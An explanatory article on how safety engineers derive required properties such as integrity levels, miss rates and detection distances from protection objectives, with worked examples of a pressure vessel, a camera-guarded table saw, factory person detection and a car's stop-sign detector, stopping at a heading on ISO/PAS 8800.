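# Deriving required safety properties of AI systems from protection objectives and damage potential

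## From a possible harm to a required property

Safety engineers work to keep machines, vehicles, plants and software from injuring people or damaging things people value. They start from a harm the system could cause, ask how bad it would be and how often it might happen, and decide how often would be acceptable. They use this to derive what the system must do and how reliably it must do it. The result is a required property, a feature that the system or one part of it must have, such as a valve opening within two seconds or a detector missing at most one person in a thousand under stated conditions. Engineers developed the method for chemical plants, presses and railway signals, and now also apply it to products that rely partly on a trained model, a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of written rules.

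### Harm, hazard and risk

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote for the committees that draft technical standards. Guide 51 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. It has no collective name for what can be harmed, but "protected values" is a convenient one. European law adds fundamental rights to these values.

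A hazard is a "potential source of harm", a definition broad enough to include a knife in a drawer. To derive requirements, engineers mostly use a narrower sense, a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions, such as a blade that still spins after someone has opened its cover. A hazardous situation arises when someone is near the blade. Harm also requires a hazardous event, such as that person reaching in.

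Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. ISO/IEC break the probability down into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of the hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm once the event has begun. A system's damage potential is the severity of the harm it could cause, together with the number of people it could affect. Most protective devices reduce the probability of harm but not its severity. A relief valve, for example, makes a burst less likely but no less violent if it happens.

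No product is free of risk, so standards define safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context, based on "the current values of society". ISO/IEC advise against using "safety" as an adjective where it adds nothing, and prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet", because readers take "safety" for a guarantee. The tolerable level depends on, among other things, what is technically achievable, what the product has to do and what protection costs, and committees should review it when better technology becomes affordable. Somebody therefore has to decide what level of risk is tolerable, because nobody can find it by measuring the product.

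The derivation runs in a fairly fixed order:

1. State the intended use: who will use the system, for what, and under which conditions. This includes misuse that the supplier did not intend but that "readily predictable human behaviour" will bring about.
2. Find the hazards that come with this use, from installation to disposal.
3. Estimate the risk of each hazard and compare it with the tolerable risk.
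4. Where the risk is too high, state what the system must prevent, and how reliably. This is the protection objective.
5. Divide the work of meeting the objective among the parts of the system, and write down the property that each part needs.

The first three steps follow Guide 51 closely. They form a loop, because a measure against one risk can create another. The last two belong to functional safety, which deals with protective devices that have to act.

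### The protection objective

A protection objective consists of a statement that a hazard must not occur and a grade. Car makers call it a safety goal, and German texts call it a *Schutzziel*. For example, the hazard "the blade spins while the cover is open" becomes the objective "the blade must not spin while the cover is open". This statement specifies what to prevent but not how. Without a grade, it would require perfection, which no builder can deliver, so engineers add a grade that specifies how rarely the system may violate the objective. The grade depends on the damage potential and on how often people are exposed to the hazard.

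IEC (2004), a basic guide to the field, works through this machine. The hazard analysis might show that nobody should be able to lift the cover by more than 5 mm without the brake coming on, and that the blade has to stop within a second. This describes what the protection must do. The risk assessment determines how dependable the protection must be, based on how badly a failure could injure the operator (from a bruise to the loss of a hand) and how often the operator opens the cover (from many times a day to less than once a month). In the finished requirement, lifting the cover by 5 mm cuts the motor's power and applies the brake so that the blade stops within one second, and this function has to reach "safety integrity level 2". Requirements of this kind always specify both a behaviour and a degree of certainty.

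Designers can often meet an objective without any such device. For example, a machine that works without a dangerous blade needs no interlock. ISO/IEC put inherently safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users last, because experience has shown that guards fail or people defeat them, and that users do not always follow instructions.

### Functional safety and its levels

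The standard IEC 61508 covers protection by electrical, electronic and programmable devices, and many industries have derived their own standards from it. The IEC describes functional safety as the part of overall safety that depends on equipment "operating correctly in response to its inputs". A sensor that switches off an overheating motor is an example of functional safety, but insulation that withstands the heat is not, although it protects against the same hazard.

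Such equipment performs a safety function, which means that it brings about or maintains a safe state with respect to one specific hazardous event. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on AI in functional safety, adopts this definition from IEC 61508. For the blade, the safe state is standstill, but an aircraft in flight has no equally convenient safe state.

The function's safety integrity is how reliably it works. IEC standards grade it in four safety integrity levels (SILs), each covering a tenfold range in the likelihood of failure. The level applies to the whole function, from the sensor through the logic to the valve or brake.

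| Level | Rare demands: average probability of dangerous failure per demand | Risk reduction for rare demands | Frequent or continuous demands: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

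A demand is an occasion on which the function has to act. The IEC classes demands as rare if they come at most once a year. A device that waits for years can break without anyone noticing, so the relevant measure is the probability that it is broken when a demand comes. If an operator opens a machine's cover many times a day, the next demand comes almost immediately after a failure. Nearly every dangerous failure then leads to a dangerous event, so engineers count failures per hour. The upper limit of SIL 2 for frequent demands is 10⁻⁶ per hour, which means one dangerous failure in about 114 years.

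The table stops at 10⁻⁵ per demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour because IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft of the standard's third edition, allows no lower figure to be claimed for a single system. These limits represent what relatively complex systems can achieve at present. The draft doesn't list which function needs which level or require a particular method for determining it. Each sector makes those choices, and some grade differently. Machine builders use performance levels, car makers use automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL), aviation has severity classes, and railways have their own principles for accepting risk.

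### A vessel that might burst

Suppose a chemical reaction in a steel vessel sometimes runs out of control. IEC (2022), an overview of the standard, describes a suitable safety function, in which a valve opens in 2 seconds when the pressure rises to 2.6 bar. Without this protection, the vessel would burst once in ten years. A burst would kill anyone within reach, and somebody is within reach a tenth of the time. The operator and the regulator have agreed to allow at most 2 fatal bursts in 100,000 years. Since only one burst in ten would be fatal, the vessel may burst up to 2 times in 10,000 years.

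Every runaway reaction is a demand on the valve, and the vessel bursts if the valve fails. With *p* for the probability that it fails on a demand:

0.1 per year × *p* ≤ 0.0002 per year, and therefore *p* ≤ 0.002

The protection may fail on at most 2 in 1,000 demands, which is a risk reduction of 500 and falls within SIL 2. But SIL 2 allows up to 1 failure in 100 demands, so a supplier who reads only "SIL 2" in the contract could deliver a valve that fails five times as often as allowed and still meets SIL 2. A careful specification also states the required risk reduction, as the IEC does in its own vessel example, which needs SIL 2 "with a Risk Reduction of 150".

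The factor of ten for the empty yard holds only if people come and go regardless of the pressure, which is a questionable assumption. If the operators walk over to look whenever the gauge climbs, they will be standing near the vessel when it bursts.

Now the company changes the intended use by building a filling station beside the vessel and staffing it day and night. The steel, the valve and the chemistry are unchanged, but somebody is always within reach, so every burst is fatal. The tolerable rate of bursts drops to 2 in 100,000 years, *p* may be at most 0.0002, and the same valve now has to reach SIL 3. Part 5 of the IEC draft lists the factors involved: how severe the injury would be, how many people are in danger, how often, and for how long. The requirement could become even stricter. Targets for the general public are normally lower than those for employees, and where one event could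 kill many people at once, the tolerable frequency usually falls as the number of deaths rises.

The company would rather not pay for SIL 3 electronics, so it changes the system constitution, the way the system is built up from parts and barriers. It adds a spring-loaded relief valve, purely mechanical, that fails on 1 demand in 100. The vessel then bursts only if both valves fail:

0.1 per year × 0.01 × *p* ≤ 0.00002 per year, and therefore *p* ≤ 0.02

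The electronic valve is now allowed to fail on 2 in 100 demands, which is SIL 1. Its requirement has dropped two levels, even though the hazard and the people beside the vessel are the same.

The two probabilities can be multiplied only if the barriers fail independently. Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, accepts a layer of protection as independent only where engineers can show that no common cause could disable it together with another layer. Suppose both valves discharge into the same pipe, and ice blocks the pipe on 1 demand in 1,000. Then both barriers fail together at least that often, which is five times the 2 in 10,000 allowed for the filling station. Better electronics would not help, because the limit comes from the shared pipe, which appears in neither valve's requirement.

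### Failures that have a rate and failures that do not

An allowance of 2 in 1,000 is useful only if someone can show that a design meets it. Engineers can show this for parts that wear out or break by chance, because manufacturers know from experience how often these random hardware failures occur. If the original valve, with its sensor and electronics, fails dangerously and unnoticed once in 250 years on average, and a technician tests it every year and repairs what is broken, a failure stays hidden for half a year on average. The probability of finding the valve broken at a random moment is then 1/250 × 1/2, or 2 in 1,000, which exactly meets the allowance for the fenced yard. If the technician comes only every second year, the probability doubles and the valve no longer meets the allowance. The IEC considers that such hardware figures can be estimated "to a reasonable level of accuracy"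 and split up between subsystems by the ordinary rules of probability.

Now suppose that an engineer typed 26 bar into the controller instead of 2.6, so the valve stays shut in every runaway reaction. Nothing has worn out, and a new valve with the same setting would stay shut too. This is a systematic failure. According to IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, a glossary entry taken from an ISO report, a random failure may have a predictable rate, whereas a systematic one occurs with a probability of 1 when certain conditions hold. Software errors, omissions in the specification and mistakes in maintenance are also systematic failures.

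A systematic failure has no wear rate to look up. IEC's remedy is rigorous development, with written requirements, reviews, prescribed techniques and tests that become more demanding at higher levels. The level of a safety function therefore sets both a number for the hardware and a degree of care for everything else. According to IEC, protection engineers in the 1970s concentrated on random hardware failures, and the growing importance of systematic failures in complex systems led to the concept of the SIL.

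There is some evidence on where systematic failures come from. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, examined 34 incidents in which control systems failed in chemical and petroleum plants and in machinery. IEC reports the primary causes by phase: specification 44%, changes after commissioning 20%, design and implementation 15%, operation and maintenance 15%, and installation 6%. The largest share of these failures began in specification, the step from hazard to written requirement. The sample is small, and a collection of incidents cannot show how often control systems fail.

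According to IEC's draft of the third edition, the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". A manufacturer may still consider a numerical target, such as 2 in 1,000 for a software-controlled valve, achieved if the system meets all the requirements of the standard. This convention rests on industry experience and judgement, and the draft retains it. National committees finished voting on the third edition on 13 November 2026, according to the listing for IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). The 2010 edition remains the published one until the third appears.

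### Where a trained model strains the scheme

Suppose the company replaces the pressure sensor with a camera pointed at an old dial gauge, and a trained model reads the needle. The valve opens when the reading reaches 2.6 bar. The dangerous error is a miss, in which the pressure is too high but the model fails to report it.

The model does not wear out, and it returns the same reading whenever it is given the same picture. Its errors are therefore systematic, meaning that it misreads certain kinds of picture every time. Nobody can list those kinds in advance, so developers count errors over a set of test pictures and report a frequency, say 2 misses in 1,000. This frequency has the same form as the allowance for the fenced yard and could easily be entered in the same column of the table, even though it counts systematic errors.

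The frequency reflects the share of difficult pictures among those the developers happened to test. Suppose the model misses 2 in 1,000 when the glass of the gauge is clear and half when frost covers it. It meets the allowance indoors, where frost never forms. If the same model is used outdoors, with frost on the glass at one demand in five, the miss rate is 0.8 × 0.002 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 1 in 10, which is too poor even for SIL 1. Hardware failure rates also depend on surroundings, but moving a valve outside seldom makes it fail fifty times as often. Doubling the equipment doesn't help much here either, because a second camera running a copy of the model, aimed at the same frosted glass, will mostly fail when the first does.

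To show with 95% confidence that a model misses no more than 2 in 1,000 demands, developers need to test it on about 1,500 independent demands without a miss. For the filling station's limit of 2 in 10,000, they need about 15,000. Nearly identical photographs from one afternoon do not count as independent demands.

The other half of the scheme, rigour in development, is hard to apply here because the required behaviour is hard to specify. For a pressure switch, "open at 2.6 bar" fully specifies when it should act. The developers of the camera would have to specify what a needle above 2.6 looks like in every light, at every angle and through every scratch. A dial is still an easy case compared with a hand or a pedestrian, which nobody has managed to describe in terms of pixels. That is why developers train models for such tasks. ISO/IEC accordingly describe functions with AI as "less specification-driven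 and more driven by observation of the data", and see a need to extend the known measures against systematic failures. If the training data leave out important cases, the model will be wrong there, however carefully the developers reviewed their code.

Examining the finished model does not avoid this problem. KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, an article from the German commission for occupational safety and standardization, notes that systems based on deep learning, the many-layered networks behind most current models, are too complex for anyone to describe in full. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the British-based Institution of Engineering and Technology, concludes that the methods for building AI differ so much from those in conventional safety standards that developers need other safety arguments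 to fill the gap. IEC's convention is of little use to these developers as it stands, because they cannot treat the target as achieved by meeting requirements written for a different kind of development.

The measured frequency is still useful evidence. IEC's convention for ordinary software provides only a record of careful work, not a measurement. Developers who know the conditions under which demands will occur, and who have tested under those conditions in the right proportions, have evidence that makers of conventional controllers often lack. The value of this evidence depends on how well they know the intended use, and they need to know it better than the valve's supplier did.

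AI can also change a requirement without being part of the protection. As IET point out, an AI system may increase the number of demands on a protective system. If a learned controller pushes the reaction harder to increase yield, and the reaction runs away once a year instead of once every ten years, then the ordinary valve in the fenced yard must fail on no more than 2 in 10,000 demands. The valve now needs to meet SIL 3, even though the valve itself has not changed.

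IET expects that developers will in many cases need a layer of fixed rules around the AI component to keep it within safe limits. For the vessel, the mechanical relief valve can do this. The outdoor camera has a miss rate of 1 in 10. If the valve fails on 1 demand in 100, both fail together about 1 time in 1,000, which is good enough for the fenced yard but not for the filling station. This again assumes that the failures are independent, and someone would have to check whether the cold that frosts the glass can also freeze the valve shut.

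## A table saw that must recognise a hand

The operator of a sliding table saw guides a board or panel by hand on a table that slides past a circular blade, so their hands are close to the teeth all day. Since May 2022 the German manufacturer Altendorf has sold such a saw with Hand Guard, a system in which two cameras film the area around the blade and a trained neural network searches the images for hands. If a hand comes too close, the saw drops its blade below the table within a fraction of a second.

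### The accidents and the objective

German employers must report every accident at work that kills someone or keeps them off work for at least four days. According to *Arbeitsunfallgeschehen 2024* (2025), the yearly statistics of DGUV, the umbrella body for Germany's statutory accident insurers, table saws and sliding table saws caused 1,929 such accidents in 2024, none of them fatal. DGUV extrapolates the accident figure from a sample of about 7% of the reports, but it counts new accident pensions in full, and the saws led to 64. Cutting machines and lever shears caused 3,371 accidents but only 16 new pensions. The saws therefore had about 3 new pensions per 100 accidents, compared with about 0.5 for the cutting machines and shears, although most pensions awarded in a year result from accidents in earlier years.

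Pensions understate the damage, because Germany normally pays one only if the injured person's earning capacity falls by at least a fifth. DGUV's *Tisch- und Formatkreissägemaschinen* (2019), a guide to equipping these saws, states that 47% of reportable accidents leave lasting damage. Nearly all of them injure a hand.

The protected value is the operator's hand. The damage potential is the loss of one or more fingers, usually for one person at a time. The protection objective is therefore that no hand may touch the running blade.

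The usual barrier is a hood over the blade, which also catches chips and dust. It has to leave a gap for the workpiece, and operators have to set it to the right height each time. Many don't, and some leave it off. The hood was missing in 59% of 99 accidents that the insurers investigated between 2013 and 2018.

### From the risk graph to level c

Machine builders use the standard ISO 13849-1 to decide how dependable a protective control must be. It grades controls in five performance levels, from a (the least dependable) to e. Its risk graph sets the required level according to whether the injury would heal, how often or how long people are near the hazard, and whether they could avoid the harm once a dangerous situation arises.

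| Injury | Exposure | Avoiding the harm | Required level | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heals | Seldom and short | Possible | a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| Heals | Seldom and short | Scarcely possible | b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| Heals | Frequent or long | Possible | b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| Heals | Frequent or long | Scarcely possible | c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Lasting or fatal | Seldom and short | Possible | c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
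| Lasting or fatal | Seldom and short | Scarcely possible | d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| Lasting or fatal | Frequent or long | Possible | d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| Lasting or fatal | Frequent or long | Scarcely possible | e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |

Saws often cause lasting injuries, so only the lower half of the table applies. An operator's hands are within reach of a bare blade for hours, and there is no time to pull back a hand that slips, which would lead to level e. But Hand Guard had to meet only level c, which was already required of sliding table saws, according to Altendorf (2022). The standard for these saws has an annex of required performance levels, as the contents list in DIN's *Holzbearbeitungsmaschinen* (2025) shows.

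For a lasting injury, the graph gives level c only if exposure is infrequent and the operator can avoid the harm. Both are plausible for a saw with its hood in place, because the hood keeps the hands away from most of the blade most of the time. Under ISO 13849-1, engineers may also go down one level if they can justify that the hazardous event is unlikely, and a working hood would support that argument too. Level c is therefore reasonable for a saw with a hood but harder to defend for a saw without one. The accident reports show that manufacturers have to expect saws without hoods in workshops, which makes leaving off the hood a foreseeable misuse.

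Level c allows between one and three dangerous failures per million hours, which falls within SIL 1. A saw that runs 1,600 hours a year would have one such failure roughly every 200 to 600 years.

### A rate that leaves out recognition

This rate covers failures such as a camera that freezes, a relay that sticks or a drive that doesn't release the blade. It doesn't cover cases where all these parts work but the network mistakes a dusty hand for a piece of beech and the hand moves into the blade.

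The network's misses could easily outnumber the failures that level c allows. Suppose a hand heads for the blade once in 100 working hours, and the network misses 1 in 1,000 of these hands. Even if the hardware never breaks, the protection then fails once in 100,000 hours, or ten times per million hours, which is more than three times the upper limit for level c. To stay within that limit, the network could miss no more than 3 hands in 10,000. To show this with 95% confidence, its developers would need about 10,000 independent approaches without a miss. The rate of one approach per 100 hours is invented, and a real one would be hard to obtain because workshops record injuries but rarely near misses.

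The insurer for the wood and metal trades, BGHM, therefore set three separate conditions for certifying the saw. According to Altendorf, the system had to work at hand speeds of up to 2 metres per second, its controls had to reach performance level c, and it needed an "appropriate hand detection reliability". *Sicherheitsvorrichtungen an Formatkreissägen* (2023), an information sheet from the construction industry's insurer, BG BAU, also lists the three separately.

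The hand speed comes from typical reflex and slipping movements, and the performance level comes from the practice for these saws. The weakest step in the derivation is detection reliability, for which Altendorf gives no number and refers only to criteria for classifying autonomous and AI systems. The accident figures show how severe the harm is, but to derive a permitted miss rate from them, somebody must also estimate how often hands approach the blade and decide how many injuries are tolerable.

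### Half a metre

The required distance is easier to derive. The system must recognise a hand early enough for the blade to disappear before the hand arrives:

distance = hand speed × time until the blade is safe

Kampf's *Milestone in occupational safety* gives a reaction time of a quarter of a second. A hand moving at the full speed of 2 metres per second covers half a metre in that time, so the system has to recognise it at least half a metre from the blade. According to BG BAU, the cameras monitor a field of 1,558 by 1,262 mm, whose edges are at least 63 cm from its centre. This leaves only a small margin, because the blade takes up part of the field.

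BG BAU gives 50 to 210 milliseconds for lowering the blade. If the quarter of a second covers the whole reaction, the slowest descent leaves 40 milliseconds to take a picture and find the hand in it. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second delivers one picture in that time. If the network misses the hand in this picture and finds it in the next, the hand is 7 cm closer. A miss rate per picture is therefore of limited use. The requirement has to specify how quickly the network must find a hand once it enters the field.

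A boundary of half a metre is also far too wide for normal work. An operator who guides a board at 0.2 metres per second moves only 5 cm in a quarter of a second, and would get very little done if the blade dropped whenever a hand came within 50 cm. The designers can draw the boundary closer to the blade and give up some protection against fast hands, or they can have the system estimate how fast a hand is approaching. The second option requires the network to locate the hand correctly in several successive pictures, which is stricter than recognising a hand in one.

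A saw with a different design has different requirements. The Austrian manufacturer Felder uses the saw blade as a sensor and measures how its electrical capacitance changes when a hand approaches. The danger zone extends only a few millimetres around the blade. A hand moving at 2 metres per second crosses 5 mm in 2.5 milliseconds, so this saw has to react about a hundred times faster than one with cameras, but it doesn't have to recognise what a hand looks like.

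The Fraunhofer Institute for Manufacturing Engineering and Automation compared the two principles at speeds from 0.2 to 2 metres per second. Altendorf's *Fraunhofer IPA study on two current safety assistance systems* (2023) reports that both systems detected the test pieces and lowered the blade, but only the camera system avoided damage in every test. This result supports the distance calculation but is poor evidence about recognition, because a test piece under selected conditions is much easier to recognise than a stained hand half hidden by a board.

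### Whose hands, and in what light

In 2019, BGHM asked IFA, the accident insurers' research institute, to find out whether the network recognises real hands, and the two organisations drew up the requirements together. IFA (2024) describes testing first the specification and then the finished machine. The function tests varied skin colour, dirt on the skin, tattoos, lighting and hand position.

Each of these factors comes from the intended use. Operators have different skin, their hands get dirty, and daylight in a workshop changes over the day. The accident figures help in choosing the hand positions. In DGUV's evaluation, 78% of the accidents happened during the cut. Most of the others happened afterwards, typically when someone reached for an offcut while the blade was still running. A network trained mainly on hands pushing a board forwards may do badly on a hand reaching across from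 the side. Some experienced operators will have lost part of a finger, so the network needs to recognise incomplete hands as well.

No test series can include everyone who will use the saw. IFA describes a start-up test that solves part of this problem. When the operator starts the machine, the blade turns only if the system detects both hands. This tests the system on the operator's own skin, tattoos and dirt, in that day's light. Anyone who joins later should first check manually that the system detects them too. The network does not learn while the saw is in use, so the version in the workshop remains the one IFA examined.

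The start-up test cannot cover conditions that change later. By the afternoon, the operator's hands may be covered in glue, or the sun may shine straight onto the table. The operator also deliberately shows their hands to the cameras during the test, whereas a hand in danger has slipped or is groping for an offcut.

The trial of 50 machines over 15 months, which BG BAU considers proof of the system's effectiveness and reliability, was too small to establish a low miss rate. Even if every saw ran 1,600 hours a year, the trial covered only about 100,000 hours. If no dangerous failure occurred in that time, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the dangerous failure rate is below 30 per million hours, which is ten times the upper limit for level c. A trial of this size can still reveal frequent faults and show whether joiners put up with the system.

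IFA was more cautious and passed Hand Guard as an assistance system, not as a protective device. For it to qualify as a protective device, the manufacturer would have had to prove that the system recognises all hands in every work situation. IFA considers this proof impossible with machine learning, so the hood has to stay on the saw.

*Einsatz von KI im Maschinenschutz* (Beckers, 2025) explains that assistance functions formally contribute nothing to the required risk reduction. They may only supplement measures that already suffice. Certification is therefore possible without a proven miss rate, because the hood formally meets the protection objective by itself. The accident reports show that in practice it often doesn't, and this is where Hand Guard could prevent most injuries.

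The classification works only if operators know about it. Altendorf promised in a 2022 press release that the system could prevent saw accidents "almost completely". A joiner who believes this has one more reason to leave off the hood. Without the hood, the network is the only barrier, a role for which IFA did not approve it. Beckers therefore wants manufacturers to make the limits of such systems clear to users.

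### False alarms and the off switch

If the network detects a hand where there is none, the blade drops and nobody gets hurt. According to BG BAU, the saw is ready again within 20 seconds, and neither the blade nor the workpiece is damaged. But at 30 pictures a second, the network processes 864,000 pictures in an eight-hour day. With one false alarm per 100,000 pictures, the saw would stop between eight and nine times a day, often in the middle of a cut.

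Frequent false alarms can lead operators to disable the protection. DGUV assumes that operators normally tamper with a protective device only if they benefit, for instance by working faster. The permitted false alarm rate is therefore also a safety requirement. Developers can lower a given network's detection threshold, which reduces missed hands but increases false alarms. To reduce both, they need better training data, better cameras or a better network.

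According to BG BAU, nobody could switch Hand Guard off in 2023. Since August 2025, operators have been able to disable the function temporarily for "clearly defined applications" on all new machines with the system, according to Altendorf's *HAND GUARD* (2026). A larger training database is meant to reduce unintentional activations, and a laser now marks the monitored zone on the table.

The option to switch the function off changes the intended use, and the protection objective then depends on the hood alone. How much this matters depends on which jobs operators switch it off for. DGUV found that rare jobs, such as cutting grooves or ripping a board on edge, cause disproportionately high accident costs because the injuries are severe. If a fifth of all serious accidents happened while the function was switched off, even a network that never missed a hand could prevent at most four fifths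 of them.

With such a switch, the operator must therefore be able to see when the protection is off, and it should come back on when the job is done, because people forget to turn it back on. Felder's saw also has a switch, since metals and other conductive materials can trigger its sensor by mistake. The switch takes a key, and a red light flashes while the sensor is off.

### A person in a changing hall

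The saw's cameras always film the same table, and the people in danger are those operating the saw, whereas in a factory hall people come and go. In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026) describe a test system they built for such a hall at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich. The robot arm is bolted to the floor, but workers and driverless transport vehicles move around it. The arm must stop for a person and carry on when only a vehicle passes.

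Their protection objective is that a forceful collision between the arm and a person must be improbable. From this they derived the requirement that the network's rate of missed persons be "sufficiently low" within the operational design domain. They defined "sufficiently low" as performance level b, fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. On the risk graph, b applies to injuries that heal. If the arm could cause lasting injuries, they would need another justification for b, such as evidence that a collision is very unlikely.

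The researchers then tested person detection on 2,520 pictures from their laboratory, in which they had marked 7,532 people. The system missed 1,897 of them, or 25%. They had deliberately included difficult cases, such as people partly hidden or fully covered by clothing, so the rate in an ordinary hall could be much lower, though still far above 10⁻⁵.

They suggest combining successive pictures. If the system misses a person in a quarter of the pictures, and each miss is independent of the others, the probability of nine misses in a row is

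0.2518⁹ ≈ 0.000004

This is below 10⁻⁵, and Kurzidem and colleagues conclude that nine pictures would satisfy the requirement, provided the misses are independent.

The comparison mixes two units, because 0.000004 is the probability of missing a person over nine pictures, while level b limits dangerous failures per hour. The figures are directly comparable only if one person an hour approaches the arm. With three people an hour, the expected number of misses is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is above the limit. As with the saw, the derivation must include how often the function has to act.

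Nine pictures also take 0.3 seconds to capture at 30 pictures a second. In that time, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second, the speed the researchers assume, covers almost half a metre. The cameras therefore have to detect people that much further away, and the arm takes additional time to stop.

The biggest problem is the assumption that errors in the nine pictures are independent. A worker who crouches to tie a shoelace looks much the same in all nine, and a network that fails on the first will probably fail on the rest. Kurzidem and colleagues point out that independence would mean there were no systematic errors, and they found three kinds: people hidden behind objects, unusual poses, and unexpected clothing such as a fire protection suit. The nine-picture calculation therefore does not apply to the cases where the network is most likely to miss someone.

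All three are harder to control in a hall than at a saw. A board can hide a hand at the saw, but the table is small and the cameras are close. In the hall, a person can carry a large box, stand behind a vehicle or approach from any side. The researchers mounted three cameras on the ceiling so that one can see what is hidden from another. This helps when a box blocks the view, but much less when a person wears the fire suit, which looks unfamiliar from every angle. The start-up test has no simple equivalent in the hall, because a visitor walking through never starts the machine.

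As a fallback, the researchers added conventional software that detects movement without recognising a person. It can detect a crouching worker who moves, but not one who keeps still. It also reacts to the transport vehicles, so if movement alone stopped the arm, every passing vehicle would cause a false alarm. To prevent these false alarms, the system has to tell vehicles from people, which brings back the recognition problem the fallback was supposed to solve.

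Kurzidem and colleagues consider it impossible to derive definite performance requirements for the network at the outset. They propose starting with a provisional requirement, testing the system, studying its errors and repeating the cycle. If no remedy works, they would renegotiate the requirement with the people responsible for the application. Renegotiating is legitimate if the application changes too. A slower arm would do less damage, and a fence would keep most people away, so either could justify a less demanding requirement. If the arm, the hall and the people stay the same, a poor test result is no reason to tolerate more collisions.

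## A car that must detect stop signs

Kurzidem and colleagues saw no way to derive firm requirements for their network at the outset. Hawkins (2025) attempts such a derivation in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, for a trained model that finds traffic signs for a self-driving car. The example starts with the number of stop signs the model may miss and ends with a test in artificial haze. Hawkins, a computer scientist at the University of York, wrote it for Britain's standards body, BSI, to show developers how to apply ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles published in December 2024.

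The protected values are the life and health of the people in the car and in crossing traffic. A car that runs a stop sign can hit another car side-on and kill several people, so the protection objective is that the car must not pass a stop sign without stopping. Three ISO documents govern how engineers derive a property of the model from this objective.

### Severity, exposure and controllability

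Car makers grade hazards with ISO 26262, their adaptation of IEC 61508. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, list its classes:

| Class | Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Too unlikely to classify | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light to moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simple to control |
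| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
| 4 | – | High probability | – |

The standard combines the classes in a table, which is equivalent to adding them up. A sum of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, the strictest level. If the sum is lower or any column has a 0, there is no ASIL, and engineers write "QM", for quality management, because ordinary good practice is enough.

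Hawkins does not grade the missed stop sign, but a rough grade is easy to work out. For a driverless car in a town, severity is 3 because the crash could be fatal, exposure is 4 because the car meets such junctions on most trips, and controllability is 3 because nobody on board is watching the road. The sum is 10, which corresponds to ASIL D. If an attentive driver at the wheel would normally brake, controllability drops to 2 and the grade to ASIL C. A car that drives itself only on motorways meets no stop signs, so it needs no grade for this hazard. The intended use determines the exposure, and the system constitution, here the presence of a driver, determines the controllability.

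A simple barrier can greatly reduce the safety demands on the software. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind BMW's first car that lets its driver look away from the road, in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. It gives the example of an ordinary lane-keeping assistant. If the assistant steers with extreme force, no driver can hold the car, so preventing this calls for ASIL D. A limit on the steering force prevents it without having to recognise anything on the road. The driver can correct the gentler errors that remain, so these usually rate only QM, and road tests can show that they are rare enough, say one in 1,000 hours. Once the driver may look away, the driver can no longer be relied on to correct these errors, so the system that recognises the road has to be dependable itself.

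According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018), the ASIL determines which of the standard's requirements apply. These cover hardware failures and development mistakes. They don't include a permitted miss rate for a neural network because, as Werling and colleagues point out, the standard derives the ASIL from classes without calculating how often the dangerous behaviour may occur. Under the standard, developers are also expected to correct every error they find, but a network that detects pedestrians at 50 metres will always fail in some further test, however many errors they correct.

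### Hazards without a fault

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers dangerous behaviour that occurs although nothing is broken. It attributes this behaviour to two kinds of functional insufficiency. The specification may be incomplete, for instance because nobody thought of the stop signs that school crossing wardens hold up. Or a component may perform too poorly, for instance when a neural network misses a sign against the low sun. The standard calls the low sun in this example a triggering condition.

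A hazard can be rare enough to need no special measures under ISO 26262 and still require a risk assessment under ISO 21448. Abbaspour and colleagues, engineers at the chip maker Qualcomm, show this with a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. A perception component wrongly places the car on the motorway when it is on a similar road alongside, and the function offers to take over. The engineers rate severity, exposure and controllability at 2 each. The sum of 6 corresponds to QM (quality management), so ISO 26262 requires no special measures for the component. ISO 21448 still requires them to assess the remaining risk, because severity and controllability are both above 0.

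They then need a criterion for how much risk may remain. A common one is a positive risk balance, which means the car causes less harm than human drivers would in the same traffic. This criterion applies to the whole car, so somebody has to convert it into a requirement for the sign detector.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires

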